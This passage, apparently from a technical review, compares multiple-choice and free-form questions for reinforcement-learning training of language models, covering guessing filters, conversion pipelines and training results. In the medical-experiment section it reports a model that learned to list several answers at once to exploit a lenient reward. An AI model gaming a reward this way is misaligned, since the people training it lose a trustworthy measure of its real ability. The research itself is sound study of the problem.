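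This argument depends on the traces reflecting how the models actually chose. Balepur and colleagues tested this by altering the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answers. This result is reassuring but limited, and the researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence". The models could also have remembered the questions instead of inferring them. Balepur and colleagues found no exact copies of the original questions, but a model can remember a question without reproducing its wording.

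When the models could see the question, their traces also contained shallow cues, but usually after the model had solved the problem. In one trace, the model remarked that some of the speeds listed for a turtle were too fast. This suggests that options-only scores overstate how often a model takes shortcuts in normal use, because a model that can't see the question has to find some other way to answer.

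Still, a harmless strategy can leave a large option gap, because a model may recognize the right legal phrase without being able to supply it. Balepur and colleagues' distinction is more useful for judging a benchmark than for judging training, because it separates badly written options from ordinary partial knowledge, and both earn the same reward in training.

### Do newer models still need the options?

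Several groups ran similar comparisons in 2026. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, gave models 670 atmospheric science problems, either with four options or as calculations to carry out in code. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical exam questions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the formats on 150 questions about the news, and *ORQA* (2026) did so on 480 questions about professional knowledge. The last column applies the formula for E to the accuracies they report:

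| Source | Model | Options | With options | Without | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | 88.1% | 45.8% | 28.8 |
| Ran and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 94.5% | 61.9% | 23.1 |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Average of 14 models | 4 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 19.1 |
| Ran and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 4 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 15.4 |
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | Average of 6 chatbots | 5 | 86.9% | 71.1% | 10.0 |
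| *ORQA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 62.4% | 53.1% | 1.5 |
| *ORQA* | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 60.3% | 54.2% | −1.5 |

The largest values are probably too high. Ran and colleagues found faulty answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. A model that sees a faulty key among the options can still choose it, while a model that calculates the true value is marked wrong. Rounding is not the cause, because they accepted any calculated answer within 20% of the key. Removing the faulty problems reduced the gap, which they measure on a slightly different scale, from 20–39 points to 12–27, and the remaining gap is roughly 9 to 20 points of E. In the medical study, Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question from the three exams they tested without options, including any that are unclear on their own.

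In *ORQA*, guessing accounts for essentially the whole gap between multiple-choice and free-form accuracy. Three judge models graded the free-form answers, so lenient grading may have raised the free-form scores. Still, the result suggests that a single figure for the gain from seeing the options would be misleading, because the gain seems to depend at least as much on the questions as on the models.

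Seeing the options can even lower a reasoning model's accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from puzzles about what characters believe about one another's beliefs, and reasoning models became substantially more accurate. When they could see the options, the models tended to look for reasons to justify one instead of working through the story. Removing the options lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

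Other evidence suggests that stronger models do not rely on the options more than weaker ones do. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) merged the options from five questions about the same passage into one list of 20 and asked models to match each question with its answer. Weak distractors help less in this format because the list also contains the correct answers to related questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 points compared with the ordinary format, while Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b lost 24. Filling the list with answers to unrelated questions caused no loss, so the length of the list does not explain the drops.

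This result does not contradict Raman and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. The merged list still contains every correct answer, so a strong model could recognize the right one among 20 candidates and lose almost no accuracy, even if it couldn't produce that answer unaided. Eltahir and colleagues also turned thinking off or down wherever they could, which makes their results weak evidence of what reasoning models do with time to study the options.

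### Did training cause the gap?

None of these studies shows that multiple-choice reward made the models dependent on options. Besides being trained with reinforcement learning, reasoning models differ from other models in their base model, pretraining data and amount of training. Raman and colleagues suspect that base models matter, since reasoning models built on Qwen did better than one built on Llama. They did not record how much of each model's training data was multiple choice, and outsiders usually can't find this out for closed models such as o3.

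In the medical results, the two models with the largest drops were both versions of MedGemma, which Google specialized for medicine. Training on exam questions might have taught them the exam format, but Nananukul and Kejriwal did not examine their training data. One of the two was also the smallest model in the study, so its size may have contributed to its drop.

The lead that reasoning models had in the options-only test may reflect what they know more than how they were trained to think. When Ovcharov asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step, its accuracy with the question shown rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. With the question hidden, it rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a change small enough to be noise. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length and stayed at chance.

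Only one of these studies trained a model with rewards and then tested it with the question hidden. In a small side experiment, Balepur and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, once with GRPO and once with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. GRPO did not do much better than fine-tuning when the question was hidden, and it helped mainly on complete questions. But both versions learned from multiple-choice data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training method. Separating them would require training two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with options and one without.

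## What do dataset builders do with multiple-choice questions, and how does conversion work?

Many multiple-choice questions have no usable free-form version. This makes it hard to compare a model trained with options to a copy trained without them, because the comparison needs both versions of every question. It is also a problem for dataset builders, who want the questions without the lucky guesses. Some builders discard multiple-choice questions, some keep them unchanged, and others try to convert them by rewriting them as free-form questions.

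### Discarding questions that a model can guess

The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI took the strictest approach, excluding multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. In *KIMI K1.5* (2025), its report on a reasoning model for text and images, the team explains that it did this because some complex problems have simple answers, so a model can reason wrongly and still pass the check.

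The Kimi Team also looked for guessable questions in its general question-answering data. It had a model guess each answer without writing out any reasoning and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right. The team found that eight attempts caught most of the easily exploited questions.

If each guess is independent and right with probability g, this filter removes a question with probability 1 − (1 − g)⁸. For blind guessing among four options, that is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. A group of eight blind guesses in training has almost the same chance of containing both right and wrong answers. The filter therefore tends to remove the questions on which guessing alone would cause an update.

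The filter still could not have replaced the ban on multiple choice. If a model guesses blindly, 10% of four-option questions remain because it guessed wrong eight times in a row, and they are as easy to guess as the ones removed. A model that always picked C would make an even worse filter, because it would remove only the questions whose answer is C.

Free-form answers vary more than multiple-choice answers in how easy they are to guess, so the filter is better at removing the easily guessed questions. It is more likely to remove a problem whose answer is 2 than one whose answer is 4,917. But it also removes questions that a model can answer from memory. If the model has memorized that thiamine is another name for vitamin B1, it will answer at once, and the filter will remove the question. This does little harm to a dataset of long calculations, but it would remove much of the factual recall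 from a medical dataset.

The filter was still in use in August 2026. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) applies it to a mixture of public question sets, dropping a problem if small models get it right in any of eight tries without thinking. It also drops questions containing words such as "How" or "Explain", because their answers may be hard to check, and problems that weak models always solve or strong models never solve. One of the sources, GPQA, is multiple choice, so few of its questions can have passed the eight-try filter if the small models saw the options.

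How much data a builder loses by discarding multiple-choice questions depends on the field. Albalak and colleagues found 117,018 such questions among the 643,374 math problems they started from, about 18%. Training sets for reasoning about images contain a much larger share, which Liu and colleagues put at 43%, 45% and 80% in three of them.

### Keeping the options

AlphaMed, the medical model mentioned earlier, is the clearest example of training on multiple-choice questions without converting them. Guo and colleagues cite it as a precedent and give two reasons of their own for keeping the format. First, rewriting a question as free-form can change its meaning or introduce made-up content. Second, rewriting removes the distractors. Experts often base these on common misconceptions, so a model with one of those misconceptions picks the distractor and gets no reward. Guo and colleagues prefer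 to keep the options and make the distractors harder to reject.

Their second reason needs some qualification, because a wrong free-form answer also gets no reward. A good distractor adds a confusion that the model might not have produced by itself. This is useful if the model will encounter the same confusion in use, but less so if it already makes many mistakes of its own on the question.

Akter and colleagues used both multiple-choice and free-form questions in *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* because they suspected that each type draws out a different kind of thinking, and they wanted variety. To make MMLU questions free-form, they deleted the options and discarded any question that was incomplete without them, such as one asking which "of the following ways" people can file taxes. They did not reword the others.

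Two recipes from late 2026 also keep the options but check them first. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) trains on four-option questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics from SciKnowEval, a collection used widely in earlier RLVR work. In some of these questions, a piece of the question text had been listed as an option and marked correct in the answer key. Others had no valid answer among the options. A verifier that compares letters can't detect either fault, so it would give no reward to a model that solved the problem properly and full reward to one that picked the stray text.

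To repair the data, the researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 review every question independently. They removed a question if the two models disagreed about whether it had a valid answer or which option was correct. They also removed it if both models rejected all the options but derived different answers. Most changes were in physics. Human reviewers then checked a random sample of 100 curated questions and judged 99% to 100% of the answers correct.

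*Sage-Med* (2026), a recipe for medical models that handle images as well as text, cut 2.5 million candidate tasks to about 300,000. For multiple-choice questions, its builders validated the options and the answer key, then compared the model's choice with the key. They also selected questions by the policy's results on eight responses, looking for outcomes that would be informative in training. If that means a mixture of right and wrong answers, the rule works in the opposite direction from Kimi's, because it would usually keep a four-option question that the model can only guess at.

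Validation of this kind deals with faulty keys. A sound four-option question remains as easy to guess after it as before.

### Converting to remove the guess

Builders who convert mostly give the same reason as those who discard. ByteDance's policy appears in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that the company trained on about 100,000 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, among other data. The team turned multiple-choice questions into fill-in-the-blank or short-answer questions to rule out guessing and get a better measure of reasoning. (Guo and colleagues attribute this policy to the right model, but their reference list points to the report on Seed1.5-VL, a related model for images and text.)

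The ByteDance team also altered some math problems so that the answers were whole numbers. That makes checking easier, but it may undo part of the benefit, since small whole numbers are among the easiest free-form answers to guess. But for BeyondAIME, a benchmark it built to test its models, the team avoided trivial answers, such as numbers that already appear in the problem.

In finance, much of the data comes from exams. *FEVO* (Pang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial model from Baidu whose developers had many multiple-choice questions, some with one correct option and some with several. They worried that the small set of possible answers would let a model earn reward without understanding the question, so they had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the questions in free form.

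They also found that they could gain data from conversion by building several new questions from the different options of one original question. For example, a question on which of four statements about bonds is true could become a separate question about each statement. Some of the new questions include one of the original options in their wording.

Models introduce errors when they rewrite questions, so Pang and colleagues filtered the results. Each question had to contain a single clear request and all the information specific to the problem. It also needed a correct solution and a reference answer that was easy to compare with a response. Questions could leave out general professional knowledge, so a question could ask what a law requires without quoting the law. The final set had 32,000 entries, but several entries can come from one exam question, so the number of independent topics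 is probably smaller.

### How Big-Math rewrites a question

Albalak and colleagues have published the most detailed account of a conversion pipeline. To find the multiple-choice questions, they first used a program that removed strings such as "rectangle ABCD", which would cause false matches, and then searched for the labels A, B, C, D or 1, 2, 3, 4 in order. They used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to look for questions the program missed. They revised the model's instructions over five to eight rounds of checking by hand, until it caught more than 98% of the multiple-choice questions.

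They then passed each question through four steps, using the larger Llama-3.1-405B:

1. **Extract.** The model identifies the mathematical concept and the facts that the question depends on. It also plans how to remove the options and what form the answer should take, such as a whole number or a volume in cubic centimeters.
2. **Reformulate.** It writes a free-form question based on those notes.
3. **Judge.** It checks that the new question has not changed, lost or added information, that the expected form of the answer is clear, and that the question makes sense by itself. It also rejects a question that still allows only a few possible answers.
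4. **Verify.** It confirms that all the expected parts are present, such as the format of the answer.

One question asked for the sum of the prime factors of 2010 and offered 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 as options. The rewritten version asks for the same sum "as a single integer". It can be answered without the options, since 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67 and these factors add up to 77.

Another question defined y₁ and y₂ as weighted averages of two different positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and asked how the product x₁x₂ compares with y₁y₂. The options were greater, equal, less, or impossible to determine. The rewrite asked for one of the symbols >, < or =. The judge rejected it because choosing among three symbols is still multiple choice. Dropping the fourth option also revealed that the relationship is always the same.

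Albalak and colleagues still dropped some questions that passed the judge. They had Llama-3.1-8B attempt each rewritten question eight times and Llama-3.1-405B three times. If neither model ever matched the reference answer, they dropped the question because they could not tell whether it was too hard or the reference answer was wrong. They also dropped questions that the smaller model solved every time.

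| Stage | Questions left | Share of those found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as multiple choice | 117,018 | 100% |
| Passed judging and verification | 88,983 | 76% |
| Solved at least once, but not every time by the small model | 48,698 | 42% |
| Passed the dataset's general filters | 47,010 | 40% |

The solving test removed more questions than failed rewrites did. It is still useful because if a model reaches the reference answer without seeing options, the question contains enough information to be solved. The test would mean little on the original multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses among four options usually include the right one.

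The losses also fell unevenly on the sources:

| Source | Flagged as multiple choice | In the final rewritten set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese school exams | 96,804 | 35,211 | 36% |
| Olympiad problems | 12,688 | 9,019 | 71% |
| US competitions (AMC and AIME) | 2,962 | 1,878 | 63% |
| Art of Problem Solving forum | 1,665 | 853 | 51% |
| Orca-Math (synthetic word problems) | 1,277 | 1 | 0.1% |
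| MATH | 1,124 | 48 | 4% |

Most of the 1,174 Orca-Math problems that the program flagged were probably never multiple choice, since the language model flagged only 111. That explanation doesn't work for the Chinese exams, where the program and the model each flagged about 94,900 questions. Those exams supplied many of the easiest problems in the wider collection, so the small model may have solved many of them every time. Olympiad problems made up 11% of the flagged questions and 19% of the rewritten ones.

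The rewritten questions are nearly as hard as the dataset as a whole. The small model succeeded less than a fifth of the time on 34% of them, compared with 37% of all questions in the dataset.

### How ReVeL sorts questions by type of answer

Mathematics suits conversion well because so many answers are single numbers. Liu and colleagues wanted a method that would also cover history, chemistry and questions about images. Their pipeline, ReVeL (short for "Rewrite and Verify by LLM"), sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, then rewrites and grades each kind differently. Simple rules pick out the questions with numeric answers, and a language model sorts the rest into three more groups. The researchers give an example of each:

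| Type | Original question | Rewritten question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Find a refrigeration system's coefficient of performance and the power it needs for 150 kW of cooling, from three pairs of values | The same task, with the answer as two numbers separated by a comma | 4.87, 30.8 |
| Keyword | Who made the vehicle in the picture? Four carmakers are listed, plus an option for "not shown" | The same question without the list | BMW, Bayerische Motoren Werke or BMW AG |
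| Open answer | "Goya created this work while", with four possible endings | Goya created this work while holding what professional position? | Working as court painter to the king of Spain |
| Per-option true/false | Which of five descriptions fits what a car will do next, judging by the view from its front? | Mark each of the five descriptions true or false | True, False, False, False, False |

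A model could have answered the multiple-choice version of the refrigeration question without knowing anything about the refrigerant. The coefficient of performance is the cooling delivered divided by the power used, so one division per option was enough to find the right one. 150 ÷ 30.8 is 4.87, which matches the correct option. The other two paired 4.07 with 31.8 kW and 4.97 with 33.8 kW, and neither fits the definition. In the rewritten version, the model has to work out the coefficient itself.

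The Goya question shows how rewriting can add a hint. The original answer choices included living in exile in England and studying in Rome. The rewritten question asks for a "professional position", which rules out both, though answering it still requires some knowledge of Goya's life.

Dataset builders can convert questions that need their option list, such as those that ask which statement is correct, into a true/false question for each option. A model that marks five statements at random gets all of them right 1 time in 32, compared with 1 in 5 for the original question. However, if the original had one correct option, exactly one of the statements is true. A policy that learned this pattern in training could guess correctly 1 time in 5 again, and it could still eliminate options.

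The models that Liu and colleagues tested had not learned to mark exactly one statement as true. After conversion to true/false, seven models, including GPT-5, marked more than one statement as true in 63% to 86% of their wrong answers. The researchers think that models compare options when they have to choose one, but judge separate statements in isolation and lean towards "true". The format therefore seems to discourage elimination at first, but training could change that, because marking exactly one statement as true earns more reward than marking three.

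The mixture of types varies a lot between benchmarks. EMMA covers physics and chemistry here, MMMU contains college-level questions with images, and MME-RealWorld asks about everyday scenes:

| Benchmark | Numeric | Keyword | Per-option true/false | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 39.0% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 4.1% |
| MMMU | 31.3% | 33.5% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| MME-RealWorld | 3.3% | 55.7% | 12.6% | 28.4% |
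| MMLU-Pro | 39.7% | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.8% |

Only the open answers need a judge model. Fixed rules can grade the other three types, which make up 72% to 96% of the questions. The highest figure, for EMMA, is a little misleading as a measure of successful conversion, because half of that benchmark kept its options in true/false form. The researchers deliberately chose this over free form for some questions because chemical structures are hard for a judge model to compare.

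Liu and colleagues compared ReVeL's grading with that of a language model that judged everything, using 600 responses from three models. ReVeL graded 98.5% correctly and the judge alone 97.3%, a difference of about seven responses. On MMMU the judge alone did slightly better, with 97.3% against 96.0%. ReVeL's clearer gain was in wrong answers that passed, which fell from 2.0% to 0.3%. This matters more for training, because a wrong answer that passes earns reward. The test did not cover models that had trained against the grader and might have learned its weaknesses.

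### Which questions survive without their options?

ReVeL rewords questions and falls back on true/false statements. Builders who only delete the options, as Akter and colleagues did, have to discard more questions. To estimate how many, Liu and colleagues ran two benchmarks through a filter that combined simple rules with a language model. The filter checked whether each question was still valid without options, and then whether it had only one correct answer. Of 1,000 sampled MMLU-Pro questions, 48.9% passed, as did 44.1% of 900 MMMU questions. When the researchers checked a sample of these decisions by hand, they found error rates of 2% to 4%, too low to change the overall result.

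Many questions failed because they referred directly to the list of options, with phrases such as "which of the following". Some were unfinished sentences that an option was supposed to complete. Others asked for an opinion, or had several right answers, only one of which was listed. For example, "Which of these is a risk factor for stroke?" has dozens of correct answers once the options are removed.

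Extra answers can also be hard to spot. The question about the sum of the prime factors of 2010 has a single answer because no factor repeats. But 2012 is 2 × 2 × 503, so a solver could count the 2 once and get 505 or twice and get 507. A list of options containing only one of these numbers would show which convention the examiner intended. Without the list, a verifier would reject one of these defensible answers, and a policy that gave it would receive a reward of 0 despite sound reasoning.

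Rewording keeps many questions that deletion would remove. On MMLU-Pro, 51.1% of the sampled questions failed the filter, but ReVeL used true/false statements for only 19.9%. If the two samples are comparable, ReVeL reworded at least 31% of the questions to stand alone. Changes of meaning are most likely in these questions, because the rewriter had to supply something that the options used to provide, as in the Goya example.

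Builders who discard the questions they can't convert also change the mix of subjects a model trains on. Suppose a dataset is half physics calculations and half law, and 90% of the physics questions convert but only 30% of the law questions do. The converted dataset is then 75% physics. Akter and colleagues limit answers to ten words, which shifts the mix in the same direction.

This complicates any comparison between a model trained on a converted dataset and one trained on the original. If the first does better on mathematics, the cause could be the missing options or the larger share of calculations. To separate these causes, researchers would have to remove the unconvertible questions from the multiple-choice version too, so that both models train on the same stems.

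## Does training on free-form questions work better?

Liu and colleagues have come closest to training a model twice on the same questions, once with options and once in free-form versions written by ReVeL. The free-form versions clearly worked better. Free-form training had smaller advantages in other experiments, and in a medical one it made the model much worse.

### The same questions in two formats

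Liu and colleagues took about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from ViRL, a collection of visual reasoning problems. Using GRPO, they trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on the original questions and another on ReVeL's rewrites. They did the same with the 3-billion-parameter version and kept the training settings fixed throughout. They then tested every model on EMMA, MMMU, MME-RealWorld and MMLU-Pro, both in the original format and as rewritten by ReVeL. These are the average accuracies:

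| Model | Training data | Tests with options | Rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 36.6% | 21.3% |
| 3B | Multiple choice | 40.5% | 19.7% |
| 3B | Rewritten | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| 7B | None | 43.7% | 28.5% |
| 7B | Multiple choice | 47.8% | 24.7% |
| 7B | Rewritten | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised both models' scores on multiple-choice tests by about four points but lowered their scores on the tests rewritten as free-form questions. Training on rewritten questions raised scores on both kinds of test. On the multiple-choice tests, the 7B model trained on rewritten questions scored one point lower than the 7B model trained on multiple choice, while the 3B model scored slightly higher than its counterpart.

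A second dataset gave similar results. After training on about 15,000 rewritten questions from Mixed-R1, another visual reasoning collection, the 7B model averaged 47.8% on tests with options and 32.4% on the rewritten tests. The 3B model averaged 39.8% and 29.0%. Liu and colleagues report no multiple-choice run on that dataset. They also give only one score per run, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

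### How much of the gain is familiarity with the tests?

ReVeL rewrote both the training questions and the tests. Models trained on its rewrites had therefore practiced the answer formats that the tests required, such as two numbers separated by a comma or a row of "True" and "False". The other models had practiced only choosing option letters.

This could matter a lot on EMMA, where half of the rewritten questions are true/false lists. A model that had learned to mark exactly one of four statements true would get a quarter of these lists right by guessing, which would be worth about 12.6 points. The 3B model's score on the rewritten EMMA rose by 12.9 points, from 5.7% to 18.6%. With options it scored 29.8%, not much better than guessing among four. Liu and colleagues give no scores by question type, so it is unclear whether the model learned this trick. But on the other three tests, which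 have far fewer true/false lists, the rewrites still brought average gains of 4.6 points for the 3B model and 5.0 for the 7B.

ViRL also contains questions that never had options. When Liu and colleagues added these to the multiple-choice questions, the 7B model's score on the rewritten tests rose from 24.7% to 29.5%, with no loss on the tests with options. This reversed the drop caused by multiple-choice training, but the score was only a point higher than before training. Training on ReVeL's rewrites alone gave a score of 34.0%, and adding the same free-form questions to the rewrites lowered it to 33.0%. Ordinary free-form questions therefore helped less on these tests than ReVeL's rewrites did. This may be partly because the rewrites gave the model practice with ReVeL's answer forms, but the two sets of questions may also differ in subject and difficulty.

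A fairer check is a test that resembles neither kind of training. Liu and colleagues built one by simply deleting the options from the MMMU and MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without them. The arrows show accuracy before and after training on multiple choice:

| Test | Model | With options | Options deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 3B | 46.6% → 50.9% | 11.8% → 11.6% |
| MMMU | 7B | 51.6% → 56.4% | 21.4% → 17.1% |
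| MMLU-Pro | 3B | 39.5% → 47.4% | 21.1% → 20.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 53.4% → 53.6% | 27.6% → 27.0% |

Of the four scores without options, only the 7B model's MMMU score fell by more than a point. It dropped 4.3 points, or about 17 of 397 questions. The gap between the formats widened in every row, as Liu and colleagues emphasize, but about three quarters of the widening came from higher scores with options.

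On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model lost 0.6 points when the options were just removed and 6.6 points on ReVeL's version. Perhaps multiple-choice training mainly made the model worse at the questions that ReVeL had to reword or turn into lists, where the form of the answer is part of the difficulty. Liu and colleagues report results with the options removed only for the models trained on multiple choice. If the models trained on rewrites also did better on that test, the case for rewriting would be much stronger.

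### Does free-form training help on multiple-choice tests?

If free-form training improves a model's reasoning, the benefit should also appear on multiple-choice tests. Akter and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one copy on their *NEMOTRON-CROSSTHINK* mixture, in which about half the questions were multiple choice, and another on the same mixture with the options removed from those questions. Four of their seven tests are purely multiple choice, and a fifth, AGIEval, is mostly multiple choice. The other two, MATH-500 and AMC23 (a set of competition problems), are free-form.

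| Test | Mixed formats | All free-form | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.18% | 74.61% | +1.43 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.81% | 54.36% | −0.45 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38.07% | 39.09% | +1.02 |
| AGIEval | 59.99% | 59.30% | −0.69 |
| SuperGPQA | 26.54% | 29.16% | +2.62 |
| MATH-500 | 77.00% | 76.60% | −0.40 |
| AMC23 | 60.00% | 65.00% | +5.00 |
| Average | 55.66% | 56.87% | +1.21 |

Akter and colleagues attribute the higher average to the model having to reason because it can no longer rely on lucky guesses. They write that the free-form version did better on nearly all tasks, but it did better on only four of the seven. More than half of the total gain across the seven tasks comes from AMC23, where five points is two of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the average lead is 0.6 points. The gain on GPQA Diamond is also two questions. SuperGPQA is much larger, so its 2.6-point gain is less likely to be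 due to chance.

Akter and colleagues' other mixtures suggest how much such averages vary for reasons other than question format. With multiple choice at about 34%, 50% and 66% of the training data, the averages were 57.5%, 55.7% and 56.9%, so the mixture with the most multiple choice did as well as the version with none. The mixtures also contain different amounts of math, so they don't isolate the effect of format, but the averages didn't fall steadily as the share of multiple choice grew. In another experiment, they changed only what the model had to write when it picked an option. Asking for just the letter, rather than the letter and the option's text, raised the average by 1.2 points, as much as deleting the options had.

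The differences were much larger in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. The researchers, mostly at Meta, had a language model write three sets of questions on the same list of topics in mathematics and physics. About 249,000 questions had mathematical expressions as answers, such as matrices, inequalities or piecewise functions. Another 300,000 had numeric answers, and 350,000 were multiple choice with 4, 6 or 10 options. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each set with GRPO and tested it on all three kinds of answer:

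| Training data | Expression answers (PrincipiaBench) | Numeric answers (AIME 2025) | Multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 10.2% | 18.1% |
| Expressions | 29.7% | 24.0% | 43.6% |
| Numbers | 27.3% | 23.8% | 43.5% |
| Multiple choice | 25.0% | 19.8% | 29.3% |

Both kinds of free-form data prepared the model for a multiple-choice test far better than multiple-choice data did. Questions with numerical answers worked as well as questions whose answers were expressions.

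Some of these gains probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model, started at 18.1% on a test where random guessing scores 25%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on the expression data raised GPQA Diamond scores by 12 to 25 points for three raw models, but by 3.8 points for Qwen3-4B, which was already a reasoning model.

Training on multiple choice alone raised the score on expression answers by 13.7 points, about three quarters of the gain from training on the expression data itself. The researchers' conclusion that multiple choice alone gives "little transferable signal" for complex reasoning therefore seems too harsh. In ReVeL, by contrast, multiple-choice training lowered free-form scores. The results may differ because a raw model has so much to learn that almost any reward for correct answers helps.

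### Is the format to blame when multiple-choice training does badly?

To explain the weak multiple-choice run, the researchers behind *Reasoning over mathematical objects* suspect that the model learned to lean on the options, for example by working backwards from them. Their own scores allow a check, because they gave each model the same SuperGPQA questions with and without the ten options. The last column below is E, the gain from seeing the options after allowing for random guesses:

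| Training data | With options | Without | E (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 12.2% | −0.5 |
| Expressions | 45.5% | 33.9% | 5.0 |
| Numbers | 46.1% | 30.3% | 8.8 |
| Multiple choice | 34.7% | 27.9% | −0.3 |

The models trained on free-form questions gained more from seeing the options than guessing would explain, but the model trained on multiple choice did not. If training had taught that model to exploit options, it should have gained more from them than the others did. It seems to have learned less overall, which needs a different explanation.

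Errors in the answer keys may explain part of the difference. The researchers created the keys by having GPT-OSS-120B answer each question eight times, and they kept a question if at least five answers agreed. If a question is too hard and the model guesses at random among four options, at least five guesses will agree about 11% of the time, and three quarters of the resulting keys will be wrong. If the answer is a matrix, eight random guesses will almost never agree, so the question would be removed. The researchers report that they filtered out fewer multiple-choice questions than expression questions, but they didn't measure how many keys were wrong in each set.

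Akter and colleagues also have a striking result that is easy to blame on the format. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset at a time, for 250 steps each, or about 32,000 questions. Training on MMLU alone cut its MATH-500 score by more than half:

| Training data | Format | MATH-500 | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.3% | 74.2% | 45.0% |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 22.0% | 69.8% | 38.5% |
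| Synthetic exam questions | Multiple choice | 54.2% | 70.5% | 52.4% |
| NuminaMath | Free-form | 76.2% | 72.9% | 52.1% |
| MATH | Free-form | 78.4% | 63.3% | 31.6% |
| Synthetic math | Free-form | 77.2% | 54.0% | 28.1% |

The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, because training on the synthetic exam questions, which were also multiple choice, raised the MATH-500 score by six points. The model also did worse on MMLU itself after training on it, so it hadn't traded free-form skill for multiple-choice skill.

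Training on free-form data could similarly reduce accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The synthetic math problems cut accuracy on MMLU by 20 points and on GPQA Diamond from 31.8% to 18.7%. The GPQA Diamond score is below chance, which suggests that the model often failed to name an option. But NuminaMath, which is also free-form, raised MMLU-Pro accuracy by seven points. Training on a single narrow dataset seems risky in either format.

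The two multiple-choice sets differ in ways that might affect the results. Many MMLU questions test recall, so a model can earn reward on them without writing out any working, and it may then skip the working on math problems too. Akter and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have trained on MMLU with the options deleted. If accuracy on MATH-500 had still collapsed, the cause would have been the questions rather than their format.

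### When free-form training makes a model worse

The medical experiment had the opposite result. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *SINGLE ANSWER IS NOT ENOUGH*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical exam questions, once as multiple choice and once after a language model had rewritten them as free-form. They tested it on four medical exam sets in both formats, with a language model judging the free-form answers. They also tried supervised training, in which the model imitates correct worked answers from a stronger model.

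| Training | With options | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form | 36.8% | 25.2% |
| Supervised, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| Supervised, free-form | 37.7% | 46.6% |

Reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions raised free-form scores by three points, while training on free-form questions lowered them by 18. As in the ReVeL study, the free-form training and test questions came from the same conversion process, so any benefit of familiarity should have favored the model trained on free-form questions.

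The reward explains most of this reversal. During training, a response earned reward if it contained the reference answer anywhere, so the model learned to offer several answers at once, and the stricter judge in the tests marked it down. Its medical knowledge seems to have survived, since it scored 36.8% with options, only 2.5 points behind the model trained on them. (The starting score of 13.4% is misleadingly low. The same model reached 31.2% when the prompt asked it to think step by step.)

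The supervised runs have no reward for the model to exploit, yet multiple-choice training still scored 1.4 points higher on the free-form tests. This experiment gives no sign that removing the options helps, but the difference is too small to show that keeping them does. The two versions also may not cover the same questions, because Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept only correct worked answers for these runs.

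The outcome of reinforcement learning also depended on the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on free-form questions fell from 35.7% to 27.6% after free-form training. With OpenThinker3 and m1, which were already reasoning models, all the training formats led to similar accuracy on free-form questions. Multiple-choice training doesn't reliably produce good free-form performance in medicine either. AlphaMed, which other researchers had trained on the same multiple-choice questions, did far worse without answer options than the model in the table.

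These figures are from September 2025 and may not be final. In January 2026, the team revised the paper, renamed it *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, and reversed one of its main conclusions. The first version described reinforcement learning as more robust across answer formats than supervised training. The revision found supervised training more stable than reinforcement learning, whose brittleness depends strongly on the reward.

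The September figures can support either view, because supervised training and reinforcement learning each had a run that failed badly on a format other than the one used in training. After supervised training on ranked lists of answers, the model scored 1.2% on ordinary free-form questions, and after reinforcement learning on free-form questions, it scored 3.6% when it had to produce a list. The fall to 25.2% fits the renamed paper's emphasis on reward design well.

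Whether free-form training works in mathematics also depends on the quality of the grader. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* repeated the training on answers that are mathematical expressions with three verifiers. The table gives the average score across all the paper's tests. The untrained model averaged 13.3%. DeepScaleR is a set of competition problems, mostly with numeric answers.

| Verifier | Expression data | DeepScaleR |
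|---|---|---|
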